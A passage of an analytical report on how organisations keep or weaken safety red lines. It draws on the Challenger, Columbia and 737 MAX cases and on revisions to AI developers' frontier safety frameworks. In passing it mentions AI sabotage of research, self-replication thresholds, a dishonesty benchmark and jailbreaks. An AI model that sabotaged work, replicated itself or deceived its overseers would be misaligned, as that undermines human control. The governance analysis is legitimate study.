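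The reversal happened again the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew), told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. The Commission thought the managers had required Rockwell to prove the launch unsafe, but it also found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident.

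Testimony from the launch director, Gene Thomas, is some of the best evidence for writing criteria early. Nobody had told him about Thiokol's objection. He said he would have expected a 53°F limit to be in the launch rules and that, with that information, NASA would not have launched in colder weather. He said this after the accident, when it was easy to say. Still, NASA had called off a launch the previous day because of high crosswinds. If the same rules had included a temperature limit, Thiokol's engineers might not have had to win an argument late at night.

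### Foam on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) found that debris coming off the external tank had violated the shuttle's design rules from the beginning. The specification allowed no debris to come off the tank's critical zone on the launch pad or during ascent, except insulation worn away by normal heating. Yet debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which pictures existed.

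Engineers at first regarded debris strikes as a danger to the shuttle. But the shuttles kept landing safely and technicians repaired the tiles, and over the years managers came to see foam mainly as a maintenance or "turnaround" problem that took up time between flights. They also called foam strikes "in-family", a term for problems that NASA had met before, analysed and understood. NASA had seen foam strikes before, but it did not understand why the foam came off or how much damage a large piece could do.

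In October 2002, foam broke off the external tank during a flight of the shuttle Atlantis and dented a booster. The foam that later hit Columbia came from the same part of its tank. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the Atlantis loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged the programme to resolve or explain it before flying again. NASA had classified earlier known losses from that spot this way. This time, managers instead assigned the tank project to study the problem, with a deadline after the next launch. They later extended the deadline, so two missions flew before the study was due, the second of which was Columbia's.

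Managers were also working towards 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station had run far over budget, and meeting the date had become a test of NASA's credibility. Some managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. The Board concluded that schedule pressure had made managers more willing to accept performance below specification. It could not show that the date affected how they classified the October strike, but classifying it as an anomaly might have delayed flights that had to happen before the launch.

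While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, found no requirement for the pictures through official channels and had a request to the Defense Department cancelled. The engineers assessing the damage learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, but without pictures they had little evidence that the damage was serious. The Board observed that they had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

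Ham had also reread NASA's rationale for flying after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an email. Even so, NASA did not treat the strike on Columbia as an emergency.

### Changes without an amendment

In both cases the original requirement remained in NASA's written rules. Comparing successive versions of the fail-safe requirement or the debris rule, as researchers now do with trial registrations, would have shown very little about how NASA was applying them.

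Waivers are the easiest to trace because an official has to sign them. They resemble METR's proposed escape clause, but METR specified in advance when a developer could use it and whom the developer would have to tell, while NASA's officials could supply their reasons when they needed the waiver. A waiver can be reasonable, since no designer can foresee every case, but six in a row for the same unsolved problem suggest that the constraint no longer had any effect.

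Reclassification moves a part or an event into a category with different consequences. The new category can be stricter, as it was for the booster joint in 1982. Outsiders can see the new category, but they need technical knowledge to judge whether it is right. NASA's handling of the October 2002 foam loss looked like a routine assignment to anyone who didn't know how the agency had treated earlier losses. Outsiders later had similar difficulty judging Boeing's hazard classifications for the 737 MAX.

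A reversed burden of proof may leave no written trace. Thiokol's final recommendation listed technical reasons for launching but did not mention that the company had started the evening having to justify a delay. An AI developer could also reverse the burden of proof without changing the text of its threshold. In the invented case, the company's policy might say that it will withhold a model unless it can rule out that the model guides novices. If executives instead ask the safety team to show that the model does guide novices, the mixed results will lead to a launch in May.

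### Drift or pressure?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the best-known explanation of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers did not knowingly break rules to meet the schedule. Engineers and managers repeatedly found unexpected damage, studied it, and decided through the proper procedures that the risk was acceptable. Each decision became the baseline for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal what their own standards once counted as a defect.

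Much of the testimony supports her. Thiokol's engineers had helped justify earlier flights, and in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the boosters were safe to fly if they met certain conditions. Even Boisjoly, who had warned in writing of a possible catastrophe, said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. After the accident, Mulloy still maintained that the cold had violated no launch rule and required no waiver. Marshall did break the rule about reporting launch constraints, but the Rogers Commission found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents and few people agreed on which applied.

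The Commission put more weight on managers giving in to pressure. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that it might lose the contract to a competitor. But Mason testified that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him.

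Vaughan explains well why NASA was still using the joint in January 1986, but her account of the final evening is less convincing. Lund changed his recommendation within half an hour, although no new test had shown that the joint was safe in the cold. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers demanded a quantitative argument, as they always did, and that Thiokol's engineers did not have one. That accounts for the managers' questions, but Lund testified that the engineers usually had to prove a launch was safe and that night had to prove it was unsafe. Pressure seems the better explanation for his reversal, although the earlier drift in NASA's standards had made a launch with known defects seem ordinary.

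The two accounts also overlap more than the debate suggests. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accidents. It also records her warning that economic strain and schedule pressure still existed at NASA. In her account, this pressure works through routine, so managers need not think about the schedule in each decision if it has already shaped how much risk they regard as normal.

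A clear red line helps when managers knowingly give way, because they have to override it openly and someone like Thomas can refuse to launch. It gives less protection against drift, because the people weakening it believe they are complying with it. A developer might release a model whose safeguards fall slightly short, see no harm, and treat those safeguards as the standard for the next model. Its staff would notice the change only if they compared each decision with the original threshold instead of the previous release.

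In Vaughan's account, most of the decisions about the O-rings came in routine reviews, months or years before Challenger's launch. This also weakens the claim that a commercial stake at launch is the main danger. A red line that guarded only against pressure in the final week would have come too late to affect those decisions.

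## How did a fixed training target shape safety findings on the Boeing 737 MAX?

NASA's managers granted waivers to keep to a launch schedule they had set themselves. Boeing went further with the 737 MAX by writing a commercial target into a contract. It planned for pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without flight simulator training, and it promised a large customer money if they needed it. While holding to that target, Boeing made a series of safety judgements about a new flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes.

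Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of the programme. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing accepted that the shorter statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) was true.

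### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to be mounted higher and further forward, which made the nose pitch up in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, the aircraft can stall, meaning its wings lose lift.

Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes its purpose as keeping handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor near the nose indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

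The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during an ordinary climb, then again after the pilots pulled it back up. It did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had misfired on the same aircraft, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew knew nothing about them.

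### A target with a price

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States and decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another. It uses five training levels, from A to E. A pilot can complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, while Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that staying within Level B was a "design objective".

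In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. The contract obliged Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing presumably agreed to the clause to win the order, but it also worked as a commitment device. Boeing accepted it years before the FAA's decision, the trigger was unambiguous, and Southwest had a strong incentive to collect. The penalty was also clearly large enough to matter, unlike those that many of the Philippine savers chose.

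The target affected the design early on. An engineer proposed a computer-based check on the aircraft's speed readings, which Boeing's 787 already had. Managers rejected the proposal in 2013, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In messages that the Department of Justice quotes, one of Boeing's technical pilots wrote that "nothing" could jeopardise Level B. Another expected to be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if the company lost it.

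### What to call the system

In May 2013 Teal listed MCAS among the risks to the training target. The same month, a group of employees met to discuss what to call it. They complained in a company database that "every new buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and the airlines. According to the minutes, emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside Boeing and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that older 737s already had.

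They checked this plan with an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to judge compliance on its behalf, and the representative agreed to it. Such representatives are in much the same position as auditors whose clients can fire them. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

The description was technically correct, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But the FAA examines new functions more closely than extensions of old ones. The House committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), whose reviewers, from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as a new function. Information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. The reviewers believed that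 if the FAA's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

Boeing replied in a letter to the House committee that it had for years told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had explicitly called it new. The committee acknowledges that some of Boeing's documents did so. The minutes are therefore much better evidence of why employees chose the description than of what the FAA knew.

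### Four seconds or ten

Aircraft engineers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Under long-standing FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, and so could justify relying on one sensor.

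That rating assumed pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance allows about four seconds for a pilot to respond to such a malfunction. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic".

Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing engineers included this result in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS, alongside the observation that a typical reaction took about four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the result. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required them to.

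The ten-second reaction mattered even if it was an outlier, because a catastrophic rating exists for rare events and some of the many crews who would fly the MAX were bound to react slowly. Boeing had some reason to regard it as an outlier, since it came from one pilot in one test. But airline pilots were less likely than a test pilot to recognise the problem, because most did not know MCAS existed.

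Boeing complied with the preset assumption about pilot reaction times and had test results in its own files suggesting that the assumption might not hold. Its staff could read those results correctly and still find the single-sensor design acceptable, as long as they treated four seconds as the relevant reaction time, in line with the guidance.

### A stronger system and an old analysis

Boeing originally designed MCAS only for a steep, high-speed turn that pilots perform to certify an aircraft but would not expect to make with passengers aboard. The MAX also turned out to need help meeting the FAA's requirements for its behaviour near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser more at low speed. MCAS could now operate from about 20 to 80 percent of the speed of sound, instead of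 60 to 80 percent, which covered nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including around take-off and landing.

According to the House committee, Boeing did not reassess the redesigned system or analyse what would happen if one or more of its parts failed. Teal said that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers.

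Some Boeing staff had asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single sensor failure could affect it. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague doubted that it was, but said a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

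Boeing itself had also required that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft and not interfere with recovery from a dive. The House committee concluded that MCAS violated both requirements. "Objectionable" is vague enough that an engineer who thought pilots would respond in four seconds could sincerely believe that MCAS met the first requirement. The requirement about dives was much clearer, but it could constrain the redesign only if someone analysed a dive caused by a faulty sensor.

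### A condition that never reached the people applying it

About three hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA official who granted the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it, or whether anyone had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request.

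In August 2016 the FAA's training evaluators provisionally approved Level B training, on the assumption that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. In effect, if Boeing changed a system that mattered to pilots, the evaluators would have reason to reconsider the approval.

Boeing had already made such a change and had told the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but not the separate group that evaluates training. In November the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them about the change.

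According to the statement of facts, the two pilots then kept quiet. A week later, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, saying the system worked "outside normal operating envelope". That was a fair reason before the redesign, but it was no longer true. The FAA published its final report in July 2017, with Level B training and no mention of MCAS.

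The people responsible for applying the FAA's condition still had the old description of MCAS, so they had no reason to think the condition was no longer met. Nobody had to amend it or argue about what "significant" meant. An AI developer could get the same result by giving outside evaluators an early version of a model without telling them what later training had added.

### Deception and ordinary bias

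The Department of Justice treated the pilots' silence as fraud, but concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee blamed much more of the company and described a "culture of concealment", but found it hard to tell whether Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals to deceive people or through poor judgement. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly, without teaching them every detail of the system.

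The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, acknowledged in 2019 that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical. The agency's later review (FAA, 2022) examined safety issues including the single sensor, the repeated activations and the system's authority over the stabiliser. Boeing and the FAA still suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant an aircraft could meet the rules and still crash twice in five months.

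Motivated reasoning fits the earlier engineering decisions better than fraud does. Calling MCAS an addition to Speed Trim and relying on the four-second guidance were both defensible choices, and both protected the training target. This is an inference from the pattern, however, and an engineer who dismissed the danger of repeated activation may have been thinking only about aerodynamics.

Simulator training also might not have prevented the crashes. It would have helped only if it had covered a false MCAS activation, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months after Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name. The training target may have mattered more because it discouraged people from drawing attention to MCAS while Boeing could still change the design.

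Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department required it to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation. That included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had estimated simulator training would cost it. A fine that only equals the saving is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks it may never be caught. In 2022, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of wire fraud. *United States v. Boeing Company* records that the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

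### Why the commercial commitment was stronger

Boeing also broke an unambiguous safety rule. The MAX's approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, so the FAA held that the alert had to work on every aircraft. In August 2017 Boeing realised that more than 80 percent of the aircraft lacked a working alert. The company planned to fix the software in 2020, and an authorised representative consented to the delay. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. When the House committee published its report in September 2020, it knew of no FAA action to hold Boeing accountable for this.

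The rule about the alert was as definite as the Southwest clause. But nobody outside Boeing could tell the alert was missing unless the company said so, and delivering the aircraft without it cost Boeing nothing at the time. A requirement for simulator training, by contrast, would have been public, and Southwest could have claimed its discount on every aircraft.

A developer's red line can have the same disadvantage. Suppose the company in the invented case had promised its customers refunds if the model was not ready by May. Its red line would then compete with a commitment that would cost a fixed amount to break and that customers were ready to enforce. The company could avoid some of this conflict by stating in its sales contracts that a delay under its safety framework is not a breach.

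## Have AI developers redrafted their red lines before they took effect?

At NASA, the written rules mostly stayed the same while managers changed how they applied them. AI developers also rewrite the rules, sometimes within months of publishing them. Outsiders can check rewrites more easily than changes in how rules are applied, because anyone can compare most old versions of the frameworks with the new ones.

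### Counting the changes

Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks one commitment at a time. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced twelve revisions in full. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company promised, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

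Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework's binding text. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened. The clearest exception was Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, in which ten of the sixteen changes strengthened a commitment.

The 75 percent figure includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu counted as weaker. Without those cases, the share falls to 70 percent. The figure also leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also gave every commitment the same weight, so Microsoft's decision to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as a developer's decision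 to drop a promise to pause. Only about a quarter of the material changes concerned thresholds or the action a result requires, which are the parts that make a red line.

Zhu also checked whether the company's own explanation of a revision would be enough to inform a reader of each change. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation. On a strict reading, these explanations did not disclose 64 percent of the material changes, including those where the company named the subject but not the direction. Microsoft, for example, announced that it was "adjusting the update cadence" without adding that reviews would become less frequent. If such partial mentions count as disclosure, the share falls to 30 percent.

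The explanations missed 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings on the strict reading, and 33 and 30 percent on the lenient reading. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to describe it vaguely if it weakened a commitment.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first, drawn from Vaughan's work on NASA, is that people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. This would explain the gaps, but not why there are more on one side. The second is that organisations tell outsiders about the formal structures they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the results better but does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new procedures.

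The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass and other Claude models checked it, but Zhu wrote the coding rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. When two further models coded a sample of fifty commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, and agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes were weakenings is firmer, because the two models put the share of weakenings in the same sample at 77 and 78 percent, against Zhu's 85.

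The study includes revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude. If Claude's judgments were biased in Anthropic's favor, the effect was small, because Anthropic's two traced revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. Excluding Anthropic's revisions, the overall share is still 67 percent.

Developers replaced nine files without changing the version number, mostly to fix spelling or broken text. By late March 2025, however, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones already available. Someone who had downloaded version 1.1 in February therefore had a different commitment from the one in the later file with the same number.

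### Anthropic's first revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other developer and explained its changes at greater length. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) goes back to the first version, from September 2023.

That first version set a clear red line by committing Anthropic to pause scaling, or delay deploying new models, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level in question. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, if Anthropic could not yet meet the ASL-3 requirements, it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to introduce. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's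 account, where the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment. Anthropic could reply that it was, since the temporary measures had to give the same assurance, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether they did.

Version 2.0 also downgraded a threshold. Under the first version, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Now this ability would only prompt more tests and speed up preparations. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a placeholder while it studied the danger, and had since concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. This reads like honest learning, though it also means that Anthropic drew the line before it understood the risk.

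In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The change had a practical reason, but it gives up much of the benefit that the hiring experiments suggest comes from drafting early.

Anthropic made two more revisions in the spring of 2025, as it approached ASL-3 for the first time. On 31 March it dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to write the ASL-4 tests early. Anthropic said that capabilities did not fall into neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

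On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so the standard took effect no more than 17 days after the change.

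Anthropic disclosed the change, published a marked-up copy and gave its reasons. For weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

These arguments are sensible, but they don't depend on any obvious event in spring 2025, and the changelog cites no new finding. In October 2024, Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers the standard covered. The timing therefore looks bad, but it doesn't show motivated reasoning, because people often examine a requirement closely, and discover which parts are pointless, only when they are about to meet it.

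### Other developers

The table gives the wording of four more changes. The 2025 revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind are also the two that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined, because both companies happened to revise their frameworks while those frameworks were being scored for the paper.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | The developer's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
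| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts would test the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Definitions "sharpened" |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Change stated in the changelog |
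| xAI, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK | Criteria for each risk with "a margin of security" and no number | None |

Google DeepMind's threshold concerned models that speed up AI research. The "2x" was only an example, so the company could always have disputed it, and the change of baseline may matter more. The earlier baseline was fixed at 2020 to 2024, but "historical rates" will come to include recent years in which AI was already helping with the research. Each new model could then look like a modest step beyond the last, as the O-ring damage on each flight did to NASA. The earlier text also covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, while the later text covers only one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the later text puts a model over the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

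The same revision also loosened other commitments. Google DeepMind had said that it "will" update its safety cases, the documents arguing that a model is safe, but the new version said that it "may" do so if monitoring showed a need. The company replaced references to three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models.

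OpenAI had introduced a similar provision in April 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system of high or critical risk without comparable protection. OpenAI listed this escape clause in its changelog but left out other changes. It had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models, and it replaced that promise with a clause that left decisions about outside testing to the company. It also stated in a footnote that smaller or modified versions of a model below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

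Anthropic also stated in its policy at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. If several companies write escape clauses like this, one careless release can loosen the commitments of all of them. Each company also has to judge how dangerous its rival's model is, and would find it convenient to conclude that the model is very dangerous, because that would let it lower its own safeguards.

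Meta changed its headings more than its release requirement. In both versions, a high-risk model has to reach "moderate" risk before release. Under the old text, Meta would withhold the model while working to reduce the risk to that level. Under the new text, it will not release the model outside the company without strong additional evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk that far. The heading, however, has changed from an instruction to stop to an instruction to look for a way to launch.

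xAI is the hardest case to assess because it published no account of any of its revisions. The number it dropped in June 2026 was a real condition on deployment and easy to check, but it was a very weak one, since a model could have been dishonest in almost half of the test cases and still passed. Losing it may have made little difference to safety. In August 2025 xAI had also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases with a statement that it "may" do so. That change has no evident technical reason, and xAI offered none.

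### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the general promise that Amodei described in 2023, along with a specific red line for training. Anthropic would pause if a model still in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. In some circumstances it would delete a model's weights. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which contains none of these promises.

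In their place, Anthropic published recommendations for the whole industry and goals for itself. It still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

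Anthropic seems most likely to face a situation between these, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. No commitment to delay applies in that case. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. A company that wants to launch only has to decide that a rival is catching up, and there will usually be some evidence for that.

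Version 3.0 also added requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger of its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger. If the report covers a highly capable model and omits important details, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the fuller version and comment publicly. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

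Zhu counted 60 existing commitments that changed materially in this revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them and strengthened four. It also added 26 new ones. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words of explanation, but on the strict reading it did not identify 58 of the 86 changes. It discussed at length the end of its promise to pause, but didn't mention that it had stopped keeping a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

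### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, as the biology tests had shown. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to impose the same requirements on everyone. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

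Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons for dropping a red line. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, so the vague threshold still worked inside the company. By Anthropic's account, the difficulty was that its uncertainty was a poor argument for getting other companies and governments to act.

The argument from impossibility is harder to weigh. A company should not promise security that nobody knows how to provide. But Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't provide that security, and it could have kept that promise. Its concern was, in effect, that the red line would eventually require it to stop.

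Anthropic objected mainly to stopping alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This may well be right, and an executive can make that trade-off honestly, but the conclusion is also very convenient for a company that sells AI models. The argument predates 2026. METR wrote an escape clause for this case in 2023, and earlier versions of Anthropic's policy said the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

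Anthropic could therefore have kept the red line and waited to see whether it needed the exception. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought that situation likely enough to prepare for. It removed the commitment because of a forecast, whereas METR's clause would have kept the commitment in force until a developer met strict conditions for setting it aside.

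The argument for red lines also offers a good defence of revising them early. If a company judges best before a particular model is waiting for release, that is also the best time to correct a commitment it now thinks is mistaken. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Waiting would have meant making the same decision with a launch at stake. The defence has limits, since Anthropic was already selling models and competing for customers in February 2026, but it applies better here than to the May 2025 change to the security standard.

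Anthropic could also have kept its promise to pause but defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. Outsiders would have found this change much harder to notice or criticise. Anthropic rejected the option because it decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### A promise its author can change

Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he described the change as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

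Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that a promise doesn't commit its author to anything if the author can change it. They and Karnofsky largely agree about the facts. In both 2023 and 2026, Anthropic's leaders could propose an amendment and the board could approve it. They disagree about what everyone else was entitled to believe in the meantime. Employees who joined because of the policy, or officials who treated it as evidence that companies could restrain themselves, may have relied on a promise that Anthropic understood to be provisional.

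A promise that can be revoked can still change behaviour for years, so the critics' claim is too strong if taken literally. Most employees in the Save More Tomorrow plan stayed in it, though they could leave whenever they liked. Anthropic says the need to comply with its policy led it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical information, and it did put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. But the critics are right about the situation red lines are meant for, when a company has a strong reason to cross them. Anthropic foresaw that it would not want to keep its promise to pause, and it removed the promise by the ordinary procedure.

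In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously sided with Anthropic. It thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. The first point is persuasive as advice to Anthropic in 2026, but it weakens the case for premise 4 because it assumes that the company would have broken the promise.

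### The versions since

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it might pause even outside the two situations described above, but it did not commit to doing so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

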